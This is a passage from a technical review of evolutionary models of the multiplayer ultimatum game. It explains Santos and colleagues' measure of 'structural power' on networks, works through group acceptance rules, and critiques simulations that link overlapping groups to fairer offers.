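Someone who wanted only an equal division would make the same offer under both rules. The difference therefore suggests that participants considered the risk of rejection, but they seem to have underestimated it. If thresholds followed a bell curve with the means and standard deviations that Santos and colleagues report, nine Responders would all accept an offer of 0.354 only about 15% of the time. The most profitable offer to nine Responders would be around 0.54 under unanimity and around 0.16 if one acceptance were enough. These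 offers differ by 0.38, while participants' mean offers differed by 0.09. The calculated figures are rough because actual thresholds need not follow such a curve.

### A model with three strategies

To explain how such behaviour might evolve, Santos and colleagues built a model with three strategies, corresponding to the fair, stingy and soft strategies in the two-player game. Pro-social agents offer and demand 0.6, Asocial agents offer and demand 0.1, and Generous agents offer 0.6 but accept 0.1. Agents play in groups of ten, with one random member as Proposer in each game. The fair split is therefore an offer of 0.9, well above even the Pro-social offer. The 100 agents in the population imitate one another with β = 1 and explore at random with a probability of 2%.

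All Responders accept an offer of 0.6, but Pro-social Responders reject an offer of 0.1. If all nine Responders must accept, one Pro-social Responder is enough to block the lower offer. Blocking it takes five if five must accept, and all nine if one acceptance is enough.

From this we can work out how common Pro-social agents must be to earn more than Asocial ones. Consider a very large population without Generous agents, in which a fraction x is Pro-social, and suppose that all Responders must accept. In ten games, an agent proposes once on average. A Pro-social agent keeps 0.4 from its own offer. An Asocial agent keeps 0.9, but only if all nine Responders are Asocial, so it earns 0.9(1 − x)⁹ on average. It also earns an average of 0.1(1 − x)⁹ from other agents' low offers, which a Pro-social agent would reject. Both types earn the same from other agents' high offers. Pro-social agents therefore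 earn more when 0.4 is greater than the sum of the two Asocial terms, (1 − x)⁹, which happens once they make up about 10% of the population.

In the two-player game, the same strategy needs 60%. For groups of ten under the other rules, the calculation gives 21% if eight Responders must accept, 53% if five must and 94% if one is enough. Requiring more Responders to accept therefore makes it easier for a Pro-social minority to grow.

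Santos and colleagues calculated how much time their population of 100 agents spends in each state over the long run. Nearly all agents were Asocial when few Responders had to accept the offer, but Pro-social and Generous agents became much more common when eight or nine had to accept.

A strict rule also limits the damage when thresholds fall by chance. Generous agents can replace many Pro-social ones, just as soft agents can replace fair ones in the two-player game. But under unanimity, Asocial agents still earn less than Generous ones as long as at least about 9% of the population is Pro-social, because one Responder can reject a low offer for the whole group. If only five Responders must accept, about 52% of the population must be Pro-social.

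The model cannot show whether offers and thresholds would decline gradually, because it has no values between 0.1 and 0.6. It also leaves out agents that offer 0.1 and demand 0.6. With so few strategies, the model agrees with the experiment only on the direction of the effect, not on the size of the offers.

### Agents that never change their strategy

Santos and colleagues then added Pro-social agents that never copy others or explore, as programmed agents in a human population might behave. For an offer to pass, five of the nine Responders had to accept it. Asocial agents would dominate under this rule without the fixed agents. When 10 of the 100 agents were fixed, over 80% of the population was Pro-social in the long run.

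Santos and colleagues give two reasons: the other agents have more Pro-social agents to copy, and Asocial agents get fewer of their offers accepted. However, rejections cannot start the process. When 10% of agents are Pro-social, the chance that at least five of nine Responders are Pro-social is about one in a thousand, so nearly all low offers still succeed and Asocial agents earn more. The initial spread must come from one-way copying, since other agents sometimes copy the fixed agents, who never copy them back.

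This depends on noisy imitation. With β = 1, agents often copy someone who earns less. If they copied only those who earned more, 10 fixed agents would rarely be enough to bring the population to the roughly 53% at which the Pro-social strategy becomes advantageous. Santos and colleagues report similar results for β = 0.5 and β = 2. However, the network simulations use β = 10 and add up payoffs over several groups, so a few fixed agents may have much less effect there. The experiment did not test this prediction because its participants played only with one another.

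### Games with several Proposers

Santos and Bloembergen, in *Fairness in Multiplayer Ultimatum Games Through Moderate Responder Selection*, have a group of Proposers make a joint offer to a group of Responders. If the average offer is at least the Responders' average threshold, the deal goes through and each Proposer keeps whatever he or she did not offer. Each Proposer is therefore tempted to offer less and rely on the others' offers. In a group of ten, a Proposer who offers 0.1 less gains 0.1 if the deal succeeds but lowers the average offer by only 0.01.

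Santos and Bloembergen simulated separate populations of 100 Proposers and 100 Responders. When groups formed at random, the average offer fell to about 0.01 and the average threshold to about 0.1, and many deals failed. They then ranked Responders by threshold and let only ten with neighbouring ranks negotiate. Offers stayed extremely low when the ten least demanding Responders negotiated, and the ten most demanding rejected so many offers that both sides earned little. Responders did best when the ten came from the middle of the ranking, earning about 32 times as much as when the least demanding ten negotiated, while Proposers still earned slightly more than half as much. Larger groups of Proposers offered less, but an equal division also requires less from each of them. With ten Responders, it requires an average offer of 0.5 from ten Proposers and 0.25 from thirty.

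Proposers can also compete instead of making a joint offer. In *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* (Krakovská, Hanel and Broom, 2025), each Proposer has a separate resource and announces an offer, and each Responder picks one Proposer. If several Responders pick the same Proposer, one of them, chosen at random, receives the offer. A Proposer whom nobody picks earns nothing. Responders do not all pick the highest offer, because they might do better with a lower one that fewer others want.

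With two Proposers and two Responders, the equilibrium offer is one half. Adding a third Responder lowers it to about 0.27, while adding a third Proposer instead raises it to about 0.73. With large and equal numbers on both sides, it is 1/(e − 1), or about 0.58. A single Proposer facing several Responders offers nothing, while several Proposers competing for one Responder offer everything. Krakovská and colleagues found offers close to these predictions in evolutionary simulations with two to four players on each side.

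In this market, a stingy Proposer loses partners to rivals. A Proposer who faces a vote has no rivals, and loses out by making a low offer only if enough Responders reject it. In a well-mixed population, each group's Responders are a new random sample, so a demanding agent that blocks a low offer in one group may be absent from the next.

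## How a network makes groups overlap, and how structural power measures it

On a network, the same Responders can vote on an agent's offers in several groups. In Santos and colleagues' model, each agent forms a group with its direct neighbours, and the group plays the multiplayer ultimatum game. An agent with k links therefore belongs to k + 1 groups, one centred on itself and one centred on each neighbour.

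### One group for every agent

In the five-agent network from the first section, A is linked to B, C and D, B is also linked to C, and D is also linked to E. This network produces five groups.

| Group centred on | Members | Fair split |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | 3/4 |
| B | A, B, C | 2/3 |
| C | A, B, C | 2/3 |
| D | A, D, E | 2/3 |
| E | D, E | 1/2 |

A has three links and plays in four groups, while E has one link and plays in two. The groups centred on B and C have the same members but count as separate groups. B and D are not linked, but they both play in the group centred on A.

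Groups vary in size when agents have different numbers of links, but each agent makes the same offer in all its groups. If D offers 1/2, it splits the resource equally with E in their group of two. In the group centred on A, D still keeps 1/2, but the other three members get 1/6 each.

This complication disappears when all agents have the same degree. With six links each, every agent belongs to seven groups of seven and plays 49 games, seven of them as Proposer. An agent that lowers its offer by 0.1 gains 0.1 in one group but 0.7 across all seven, provided that every group still accepts. With β = 10, the probability that an agent imitates a neighbour is 73% if the neighbour earns 0.1 more and 99.9% if it earns 0.7 more.

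Researchers had already formed groups in this way for public goods games, in which members can contribute to a common pot that is multiplied and split equally among all members. Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, note that agents in such models play with their neighbours' neighbours but copy only their direct neighbours. On a ring where everyone has six links, an agent plays with twelve others but can copy only six. When Peña and Rochat let agents copy anyone they had played with, contributions became slightly more common on rings and less common on scale-free networks. The ultimatum game may respond differently, but the result is a reason to distinguish the agents someone plays with from the agents they can copy.

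### The power of one agent over another

Santos and colleagues define the structural power of A over B as the fraction of B's groups that also include A. It can be calculated directly from the links:

structural power of A over B = (2 × link + common neighbours) / (k_B + 1)

Here "link" is 1 if A and B are linked and 0 if they aren't, and k_B is B's degree. Linked agents A and B meet in at least two groups, one centred on each of them. Each neighbour they share adds another group, centred on that neighbour. The denominator is the number of groups in which B plays.

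In the five-agent network, A and B have a link and one common neighbour, C, so they share three groups. B plays in only those three, so A's power over B is 3/3, or 1. A plays in four, so B's power over A is 3/4. A and E have no link, but they share one group through their common neighbour, D. E plays in two groups, so A's power over E is 1/2, while E's power over A is 1/4.

The numerator is the same in both directions, so power is unequal only when the two agents play in different numbers of groups. The most extreme case is a star, in which a hub is linked to k leaves that have no other links. Each leaf plays in two groups, and the hub is in both, so the hub's power over a leaf is 1. The hub plays in k + 1 groups, and each leaf is in two of them, so a leaf's power over the hub is 2/(k + 1), or 0.2 with nine leaves. Two leaves meet only in the hub's group, so each has a power of 1/2 over the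 other.

Every member proposes once in each group, so A's power over B is the share of B's offers that A votes on. It is also the share of B's groups in which B receives part of A's offer if it is accepted. In a well-mixed population of 1,000 with random groups of seven, A would be in only about 0.6% of B's groups (6/999).

The influence of a vote can vary between groups, however. In the star with nine leaves, when a leaf proposes in its own group of two, the hub is the only Responder and decides alone. When the same leaf proposes in the hub's group of ten, the hub has one of nine votes. Structural power counts these groups equally and ignores the group acceptance rule. It measures how regularly two agents meet, but how much influence this gives them depends on the rest of the game. Peña and Rochat tried giving more weight to meetings in smaller groups when deciding how often agents should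 copy one another.

### Averages for an agent and a network

An agent's structural power is its average power over all the agents it meets, directly or through a common neighbour. In the five-agent network, A has a power of 1 over B, 1 over C, 2/3 over D and 1/2 over E, for an average of 0.79. B never meets E, so B's average covers only A, C and D, and comes to 0.69.

This average measures an agent's power over others, which can differ from their power over it. E has a power of 1/4 over A and 2/3 over D, for an average of 0.46. But A and D have an average power of 0.75 over E, because E plays in so few groups.

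The structural power of a network is the average over all its agents. For the five-agent network, it is 0.64:

(0.79 + 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.54 + 0.46) / 5 ≈ 0.64.

Such an average can hide large differences in power between agents. In the star with nine leaves, the hub has an average power of 1 and each leaf has 0.47, so the network's value is 0.52. A ring has nearly the same value, calculated below, although all its agents have equal power.

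### Counting partners

An agent's structural power is much simpler to find when all agents have the same degree k. The agent plays in k + 1 groups, each with k other members, so there are k(k + 1) places for partners. A partner who shares three groups with the agent fills three of these places. The numbers of groups shared with each partner therefore always add up to k(k + 1).

To turn shared groups into power, we divide by the number of groups in which each partner plays, which is k + 1 for everyone. The agent's power over all its partners thus adds up to k, and its average is

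structural power = k / (number of different agents it meets).

With six links, an agent has 42 places to fill. The fewer different agents fill them, the more often it meets each one.

| Network with six links per agent | Different agents met | Structural power | Clustering coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated group of seven | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring | 12 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Triangle-free ring | 16 | 0.375 | 0 |
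| Random network | about 36 | about 0.17 | about 0 |

In an isolated group of seven, every agent has a link to every other agent. All seven groups have the same members, so each agent meets the same six partners every time.

On the ring, an agent's furthest neighbours are three places away and have links reaching three places further. The agent therefore meets the six nearest agents on each side, twelve in all. Likewise, an agent on a large enough ring of any even degree k has 2k partners, so the structural power of such a ring is 0.5 however many links its agents have.

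In a large random network, hardly any of an agent's neighbours are linked to one another or share another neighbour besides the agent, so the links branch out like a tree. If every agent has six links, each of an agent's six neighbours leads to five new agents, which makes 6 + 30 = 36 partners. With k links per agent, there are about k² partners, so structural power is about 1/k and falls as agents gain links.

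Even this value is above the minimum, because two linked agents always share at least two groups. If each agent belonged to seven groups of seven and met no other agent in more than one of them, it would have 42 different partners and a structural power of 1/7, or 0.14. Forming groups from neighbourhoods therefore builds in some overlap, as Peña and Rochat stress. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* by specifying the groups directly instead of deriving them from links.

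The formula also explains why networks with high structural power split into communities. An agent has few different partners only if its neighbours' links mostly lead back to agents it already meets. Santos and colleagues illustrate this with networks of 100 agents that have six links on average. Communities become more distinct as structural power rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.65. If every agent had exactly six links, each would have about 30, 15 and 9 different partners at these three values.

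For networks of equal degree, then, structural power depends only on the number of different partners. It doesn't measure how evenly an agent's meetings are spread among them, or whether it meets its neighbours most often. The triangle-free ring shows how much these patterns can vary.

### Meeting often without a link

To build a triangle-free ring, Santos and colleagues arrange agents in a circle and link each one to the nearest agents at odd distances. With six links, these are the agents one, three and five places away on either side. Every link joins an odd-numbered agent to an even-numbered one, so two neighbours of the same agent are never linked to each other.

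The table below shows, for both rings, the number of groups (out of seven) that two agents share at each distance along the circle.

| Places apart | Ring | Triangle-free ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 (linked) | 2 (linked) |
| 2 | 5 (linked) | 5 |
| 3 | 4 (linked) | 2 (linked) |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 (linked) |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |

On the ordinary ring, agents meet their neighbours most often. On the triangle-free ring, an agent shares five of its seven groups with an unlinked agent two places away, but only two with each of its neighbours. For example, agents 1 and 3 are not linked, but they share five neighbours, which are agents 2, 4 and 6 and the two nearest even-numbered agents on the other side of agent 1. Agents 1 and 3 meet in the group of each of these five. Agents 1 and 2 are linked but share no neighbours, so they meet only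 in agent 1's group and agent 2's group.

Agent 3 votes on five of agent 1's seven offers, but agent 1 cannot copy agent 3 directly because agents copy only their neighbours. Agent 3's strategy can reach agent 1 only if one of their common neighbours copies it first.

The overlap comes from squares (loops of four links), such as the one from agent 1 to 2, 3, 4 and back to 1. Agents at opposite corners of a square have two common neighbours, so they share at least two groups. The clustering coefficient does not reflect this overlap, since it is zero on this ring.

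This limitation is well known for bipartite networks, in which nodes fall into two sets and links run only between the sets. The triangle-free ring is bipartite, with odd-numbered agents in one set and even-numbered agents in the other. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) explains that such networks cannot contain triangles, so their clustering coefficient is always zero, and describes an alternative that counts squares. *Cycles and clustering in bipartite networks* also adds a coefficient for squares to the usual one for triangles. Structural power covers both triangles and squares with one number, because it counts two agents' common neighbours whether or not the agents are linked.

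In the square lattice, a less artificial example, each agent has four neighbours and meets eight more agents through them, so its structural power is 4/12, or 0.33. The value is about 4/16, or 0.25, in a random network with four links per agent, and 0.5 on a ring. Unlike the clustering coefficient, structural power ranks the three networks in the same order as the offers in Wedgwood's simulations. But Wedgwood's agents played in pairs, so nobody voted on anyone else's deal, and the measure can only reflect how compact the neighbourhoods are in those simulations.

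In group games, meetings between unlinked agents can change the outcome. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, studied how random errors in imitation affect agents who contribute to a common pot. When agents played in pairs, contributors did best with a moderate amount of error on lattices without triangles, but with almost none on a lattice with triangles. When agents played in groups with all their neighbours, contributors did best with almost no error on every network tested. Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that shared groups connect unlinked agents much as triangles do.

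They found the same change on a random network with four links per agent, where unlinked agents rarely share more than one group. So this effect seems to require only that unlinked agents meet at all. Peña and Rochat's comparison of a ring, a lattice and a random network is closer to a test of how often they meet. With degree and group size held constant, contributions were generally as common or more common on networks where groups overlapped more. But agents on those networks also had fewer different partners. The two effects are hard to separate because, by the equal-degree formula, each agent has the same number of places to fill, so meeting the same agents more often means meeting fewer agents.

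### Structural power in real networks

Santos and colleagues calculated structural power for seven real networks and compared each with two random networks. One had the same number of nodes and average degree as the real network. The other also preserved each node's degree.

| Network | Nodes | Average degree | Structural power | Random, same average degree | Random, same degree for every node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
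| Facebook sample | 4,039 | 44 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Enron email | 36,692 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Co-authors, astrophysics | 18,772 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Co-authors, condensed matter | 23,133 | 8 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Co-authors, general relativity | 5,242 | 6 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Co-authors, particle physics phenomenology | 12,008 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Co-authors, particle physics theory | 9,877 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

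Every real network has a higher structural power than its random counterparts. In the email network, part of the difference comes from how many links each address has. Swapping links at random while keeping each address's number of links gives a structural power of 0.15, compared with 0.10 when only the average number is kept. This is probably because hubs have great power over nodes with few links, as in the star, whatever the rest of the network looks like.

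The values in the fourth column are not directly comparable because the average degree ranges from 5 to 44. For five of the seven networks, the simple estimate of 1/k is within 0.01 of the value for a random network with the same average degree, so a network with 20 links per node has a much lower baseline than one with six. The general relativity network has nearly three times the structural power of the Facebook sample, but its value is only 2.0 to 2.4 times that of its random counterparts, while the Facebook sample's is 2.8 to 3.5 times that of its own.

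An agent can have less structural power over someone yet share more groups with them. For example, a power of 0.41 over someone with six links means sharing about three of that person's seven groups, while a power of 0.14 over someone with 44 links means sharing about six of 45. The measure cannot determine which of these gives an agent more influence.

Clustering and structural power also differ in real networks. The Facebook sample has an average clustering coefficient of 0.61, according to SNAP's *Social circles*, a page in Stanford University's public collection of network data. That is close to the coefficient of a ring with six links per agent, but the ring's structural power is 0.5 and the sample's is 0.14. This is probably due in part to how the sample was built. It combines the friend networks of ten people, each of whom is linked to all of his or her friends. Any two friends of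 the same person therefore meet in that person's group, even if they have no other connection. The ten networks average at least 400 people each, so this adds many partners who share very few groups. The value of 0.14 therefore describes this sample better than it describes Facebook as a whole.

In the general relativity network, a paper links all of its authors to one another, according to SNAP's *General Relativity and Quantum Cosmology collaboration network*. Three people whose only paper is one they wrote together therefore form an isolated group with a structural power of 1. About 21% of authors are outside the largest connected part of the network, and they average two co-authors each, so many of them probably belong to such groups. If all of them did, they would account for about half of the network's structural power of 0.41, and the remaining authors would average 0.26.

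A list of links also doesn't show which groups people actually formed. Suppose a physicist has written three papers, each with two different co-authors who have written nothing else. These people formed three groups of three. Forming groups from neighbourhoods instead gives seven groups, including one that contains all seven people. Because of that group, co-authors of different papers have a structural power of 1/3 over each other, even though they never worked together.

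*Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar example, in which four real groups among six people become six groups of two to six members. According to *Disentangling Social and Group heterogeneities* (Gómez-Gardeñes, Vilone and Sánchez, 2011), people rarely involve all their contacts in one task, and real groups tend to overlap only slightly. The figures for real networks therefore show how much groups would overlap if everyone played with all their contacts at once, which may be considerably more than they overlap in practice.

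## Simulations that raise and lower structural power

In 2017, Santos and colleagues ran the multiplayer ultimatum game on networks with different structural power to test whether overlap between groups changes what agents offer. They first compared a ring with a random network and a well-mixed population, then gradually rewired a triangle-free ring, and finally built networks with a structural power chosen in advance.

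### How a run works

Each simulation has 1,000 agents with six links on average. Every agent starts with a random offer p and a random acceptance threshold q, both multiples of 0.01 between 0 and 1. A run lasts 50,000 generations of 1,000 update steps each, so each agent gets on average one chance per generation to revise its strategy.

1. The program picks a random agent, A, and one of its neighbours, B.
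2. With a probability of 0.001, A adopts a random offer and threshold, and the step ends.
3. Otherwise, the program calculates what A and B each earn in total from all their groups.
4. A copies B's offer and threshold with the probability given by the imitation rule, with β = 10.
5. If A copies, each of the two values shifts by a separate random amount of up to 0.05 in either direction. A value that would fall below 0 or rise above 1 bounces back, so −0.03 becomes 0.03.

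Teixeira and colleagues later published pseudo-code for a nearly identical step.

Suppose everyone on a ring with six links per agent accepts any offer of at least 0.4, and everyone offers 0.5 except A, who offers 0.4. A keeps 0.6 in each of its seven groups and receives 3.5 in total from the others' offers, for a payoff of 7.7. B, who is next to A on the ring, shares six groups with A and gets slightly less in each because of A's lower offer, for a payoff of 6.9. If B compares itself with A, it copies A with a probability of 99.97%.

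On a random network, A and B would usually share only two groups, and A's lead would be 0.73 instead of 0.8. So when every offer passes, more overlap slightly helps the stingier agent, because its neighbours bear more of the loss from its low offers. Any advantage of overlap for fair agents must come from rejected offers or from the way strategies spread.

Random exploration introduces about one new strategy per generation in the whole population. Copying errors create far more variety. An agent copies a neighbour with an equal payoff half the time, so when everyone earns about the same, roughly 500 agents per generation end up with slightly altered strategies.

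Santos and colleagues ran each setting 100 times, using ten networks of each type, and averaged offers and thresholds over the last 12,500 generations. They show these averages in graphs but do not give the numbers in the text, and their data statement refers readers back to the paper. They conclude that some networks produce fairer strategies than others, but do not claim that offers reach the fair split, which is 6/7, or 0.86, in a group of seven. In a group of that size, a Proposer who offers 0.7 keeps 2.6 times as much as each Responder gets, and one who offers 0.8 keeps 1.5 times as much.

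### Ring, random network and well-mixed population

In the first comparison, Santos and colleagues varied the group acceptance rule M on a ring, on a homogeneous random network and in a well-mixed population. Every group had seven members, six of them Responders, so changing M has an effect only when it changes the number of Responders who must accept. For example, every value of M above 5/6 requires all six to accept.

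Offers and thresholds were higher on the ring than on the random network. Stricter acceptance rules raised offers in all three populations, but much more on the ring. Thresholds also rose with M, but only on the ring.

The comparison between the ring and the random network is better controlled than the one between the ring and the well-mixed population, because agents on both networks have six links and play 49 games. Santos and colleagues do not explain how many groups an agent in the well-mixed population plays in before it compares payoffs. If it plays in only one, payoff differences are about a seventh as large as on the networks, which makes selection weaker at the same β. Weaker selection tends to raise offers, so comparing the ring with the well-mixed population might then understate the ring's benefit.

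Santos and colleagues conclude that a network has no positive effect when agents do not meet the same partners often enough. This suggests that the rise in offers is far from proportional to structural power, which is about 0.006 in a well-mixed population with random groups of seven, 0.17 on the random network and 0.5 on the ring. If it were proportional, the random network would achieve about a third of the ring's improvement over the well-mixed population. Wedgwood's pairwise simulations also found that offers on random networks were no higher than in a well-mixed population.

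A ring differs from a random network in structural power, clustering coefficient (0.6 instead of nearly zero) and average path length (about 84 links instead of about 4). Any of these differences could explain the higher offers.

### Rewiring a ring without triangles

To separate clustering from structural power, Santos and colleagues started from the triangle-free ring, which has a clustering coefficient of zero but a structural power of 0.375. They randomly swapped the ends of links, as Kuperman and Risau Gusman had done on an ordinary ring, so every agent kept six links. They swapped each link at most once and skipped any swap that would have duplicated an existing link. Swapping all the links produced a homogeneous random network. In all these simulations, an offer passed only if half of the Responders accepted it.

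The clustering coefficient stayed close to zero, rising only to 0.003. Path length and structural power both fell, but path length fell faster because a few long-range links shorten most paths in a ring. Swapping 1% of the links (30 out of 3,000) cuts the average path length, initially about 51, by well over half. By contrast, each swapped link affects structural power only in the groups near its ends.

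The following estimates of how slowly this happens assume that two agents still meet through a common neighbour if both keep their links to that neighbour, and that swapped links connect agents who were not partners before.

| Links swapped | Different agents met | Structural power | Original squares still intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 0.375 | 100% |
| 1% | 17 | 0.36 | 96% |
| 10% | 21 | 0.28 | 66% |
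| 50% | 34 | 0.18 | 6% |
| 100% | 36 | 0.17 | 0% |

Santos and colleagues found that offers and thresholds fell along with structural power and did not follow path length or clustering. If short paths made agents less fair, most of the fall in offers should have come with the first few percent of swaps. If fairness required triangles, offers should have been low from the start and hardly changed. The number of links per agent cannot explain the fall either, because it stayed constant.

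This is the strongest of the three comparisons, but it does not isolate structural power. The squares in the original ring disappear at a similar rate (last column of the table). As on the square lattice, squares can help clusters of similar agents survive even without group votes. In Kuperman and Risau Gusman's two-player simulations, offers also fell as swaps broke up the ring. Running the two-player game on the triangle-free networks would show how much of the decline remains without group votes, but Santos and colleagues do not report such a control.

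### Networks built to a chosen structural power

The third comparison covers a wider range of structural power. Santos and colleagues started from a random network and moved one link at a time. They kept a move if the network stayed connected and its structural power increased. They also kept some moves that lowered structural power, each with a probability of 0.001 times the remaining distance to the target. If structural power is 0.2 and the target is 0.6, this probability is 0.0004. Accepting a few bad moves helps this kind of search escape arrangements that no single move can improve.

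Offers and thresholds were higher on networks with higher structural power. Stricter acceptance rules also raised thresholds when structural power was between 0.4 and 0.58, which includes the ordinary ring at 0.5. The two results for thresholds therefore agree, although the networks were built differently.

The moves kept the average number of links at six but did not preserve each agent's number. Some agents could therefore end up in more groups than others, and groups could differ in size. Agents with more links add up payoffs from more games, so neighbours may copy them more often regardless of their structural power. The fair offer also varies with group size, so the 6/7 benchmark fits only groups of average size.

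Clustering probably increased as well, because the easiest way to make agents meet repeatedly is to link their neighbours to one another. The third comparison shows that the pattern extends to networks whose agents have different numbers of links, but the likely change in clustering makes it weaker evidence than the second that structural power causes the pattern.

### Why communities appear

As structural power rose, the networks split into communities. Santos and colleagues connect this to human social networks, which often have communities too. They suggest that communities help because a single agent with a high threshold may block most of an unfair neighbour's offers.

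A simple example shows why the search produces communities. Isolated groups of seven have a structural power of 1 but do not form a connected network. They can be connected by removing one link from each group and linking the two agents who lost it to the neighboring groups, one on each side. Everyone still has six links. Five members of each group meet 8 different agents, and the two connecting members meet 12. The structural power of the connected network is still 0.68.

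Santos and colleagues go further and say that high structural power distinguishes networks with communities. This is true only if the communities are small compared with the number of links per agent. Suppose 1,000 agents form ten communities of 100, with six random links per agent inside each community and almost none between communities. Modularity, Mosleh and Heydari's measure of community strength, would be about 0.9, close to its maximum. But each agent would meet about 31 different partners, so structural power would be only 0.19, barely more than in a random network of the whole population.

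High structural power is also possible without separate communities if some agents have far more links than others. Suppose three hubs are linked to each other and to all 997 remaining agents, who have no other links. The average number of links is again about six. Each ordinary agent plays in four groups, one centred on itself and one on each hub. Any two ordinary agents meet in the three hub groups, so each has a structural power of 3/4 over the other. The network's structural power is about 0.75, higher than in the chain of small groups.

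Most of this overlap is in groups of 1,000, where a single vote rarely matters and an equal division requires an offer of 0.999. These agents probably behave differently from those in small communities. Simulating the two networks could therefore help separate the effects of structural power, community strength and group size. Mosleh and Heydari found higher offers on networks with stronger communities, but they used a two-player game and did not measure structural power.

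### Fewer partners or more meetings

The second comparison by Santos and colleagues supports the claim that structural power predicts offers better than clustering or path length does among networks with six links per agent. This is weaker than their own claim that structural power is "instrumental and sufficient" for identifying the networks that maximise fairness. The comparison also cannot show that frequent meetings cause fairness, because agents with six links each can meet the same partners more often only by having fewer partners. The fairer offers could equally be attributed to having fewer partners.

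If frequent meetings matter, an organisation could encourage fairness by putting the same people on several committees, but if a small circle of partners is enough, a single committee might do just as well.

The networks also determine whom agents can copy. On a ring, an agent's neighbours mostly copy one another, so a successful strategy forms a cluster. Rewiring breaks up these clusters as it separates the groups, so Santos and colleagues changed both together. A model could keep the ring's groups while letting agents copy anyone in the population, or keep the ring for copying while forming groups at random. Either version would show whether overlap in play is enough without overlap in copying.

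All their networks have an average of six links per agent, so the simulations also leave open whether structural power alone can explain fairness. If it could, all ordinary rings should be about equally fair, at least relative to the fair split for their group size, because their structural power is always 0.5. But in Wedgwood's two-player simulations, where the fair split was always 1/2, offers were much lower on rings with more neighbours per agent. Group games might behave differently, which would be easy to test by simulating them on rings with different numbers of neighbours per agent.

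Agents with more links play more games, so their payoffs add up over more games and selection becomes stronger unless β is adjusted. Varying the number of links without adjusting β would therefore mix the effect of having more partners with the effect of stronger selection.

The remaining limits are that agents always use the same imitation rule and that their links never change. Agents therefore cannot leave a group where they keep getting unfair offers, or exclude an agent that makes them. Earlier studies cited in *Evolution of favoritism and group fairness in a co-evolving three-person ultimatum game* found that fairness evolves more easily when agents can switch partners. If so, the simulations may underestimate how fair agents become, or overestimate how much structural power matters when agents can leave.

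### Replications and related models

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of these simulations or a later study that varies structural power in the multiplayer ultimatum game. Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2018) summarised their earlier results in *Multiplayer ultimatum games and collective fairness in networked communities* but did not repeat the experiments.

The closest extension is the 2021 model of Teixeira and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2017 paper. They kept the population size, selection strength, copying errors and exploration rate, but ran the simulations for 200,000 generations and used networks with hubs and an average of 4, 8 or 16 links. They report similar results with 10,000 agents, which is some evidence that the results of such models do not depend on a population of 1,000. They neither varied nor reported structural power, so their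 study does not test its role. Their main question was which member of a group should propose, and their formula treats thresholds differently.

Wang and colleagues (2025) studied overlap in public goods games where every agent belonged to the same number of groups and every group had the same number of members. They varied only how many members the groups had in common. With more overlap, contributing began to spread at a lower multiplication of the pot. They used one rule for updating strategies. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2024) derived conditions for five rules in *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph* and also found that overlap tends to favour contributors. A hypergraph is a network in which one connection can join any number of agents, so each connection can represent a group.

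These results make it more plausible that the pattern in the ultimatum game holds under more than one imitation rule. But contributors to a common pot cannot veto proposals, so the similar results do not show that voting causes the effect. Fixing the number and size of groups also does not separate the effect of meeting often from the effect of having few partners.

Hypergraphs can nevertheless separate the two. Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, argue that overlap is hard to study when each group consists of an agent and its neighbours, and that hypergraphs suit multiplayer games better. In their model, an agent picks one of its groups at random and then compares itself with a random member of that group. It can therefore copy anyone it plays with, unlike agents in the 2017 model.

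A simulation could place every agent in exactly two groups of seven, with no two agents meeting in both. Each agent would have twelve partners and share one of its two groups with each of them, so structural power would be 0.5. An agent on an ordinary ring with six links has the same number of partners and the same structural power, but it meets each partner in 3.5 groups on average. If β were adjusted for the smaller number of games, any remaining difference in offers could not come from structural power or the number of partners. Equal offers would suggest that agents can become fairer without meeting the same partners in several groups. Groups built from neighbourhoods cannot be used for this test, because linked agents always meet in at least two of them.

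## Why meeting the same partners in several groups could raise offers

Santos and colleagues attribute the effect of structural power to rejections. A strict Responder, meaning one with a high acceptance threshold, punishes stingy Proposers by voting against their offers. If this Responder belongs to most of a Proposer's groups, it may block nearly all of the Proposer's low offers on its own. If the groups have few members in common, each group needs its own strict Responder to block them. Santos and colleagues add that a strict agent who makes fair offers may be the only one in its neighbourhood whose offers pass, which gives it an advantage over its neighbours.

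### One strict Responder

Take a Proposer who plays in seven groups of seven, where all six Responders must accept. It offers p, and everyone accepts this except one strict Responder, who demands q. If S is the strict Responder's structural power over the Proposer, the low offer passes in a fraction 1 − S of the groups and earns (1 − S)(1 − p) per group on average. An offer of q passes in every group and earns 1 − q. Raising the offer to q therefore pays if

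1 − q > (1 − S)(1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.6, the higher offer earns 0.4 in each of seven groups, or 2.8 in total. Two agents next to each other on a ring share six groups, so S is 6/7. The low offer then passes in only one group and earns 0.8, so the Proposer should raise it. Two linked agents on a random network usually share two groups, so S is 2/7. The low offer then passes in five groups and earns 4, so the Proposer should keep it. The two offers would earn the same at S = 1/2.

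By the same condition, a Proposer should be willing to meet any demand up to p + S(1 − p). For a Proposer who now offers 0.2, the limits are as follows.

| Groups shared, out of seven | Example | Highest demand worth meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Next to each other on a ring | 0.89 |
| 5 | Two places apart on a ring, with or without triangles | 0.77 |
| 4 | Three places apart on an ordinary ring | 0.66 |
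| 2 | Linked on a random network or a triangle-free ring | 0.43 |
| 1 | Two links apart on a random network | 0.31 |

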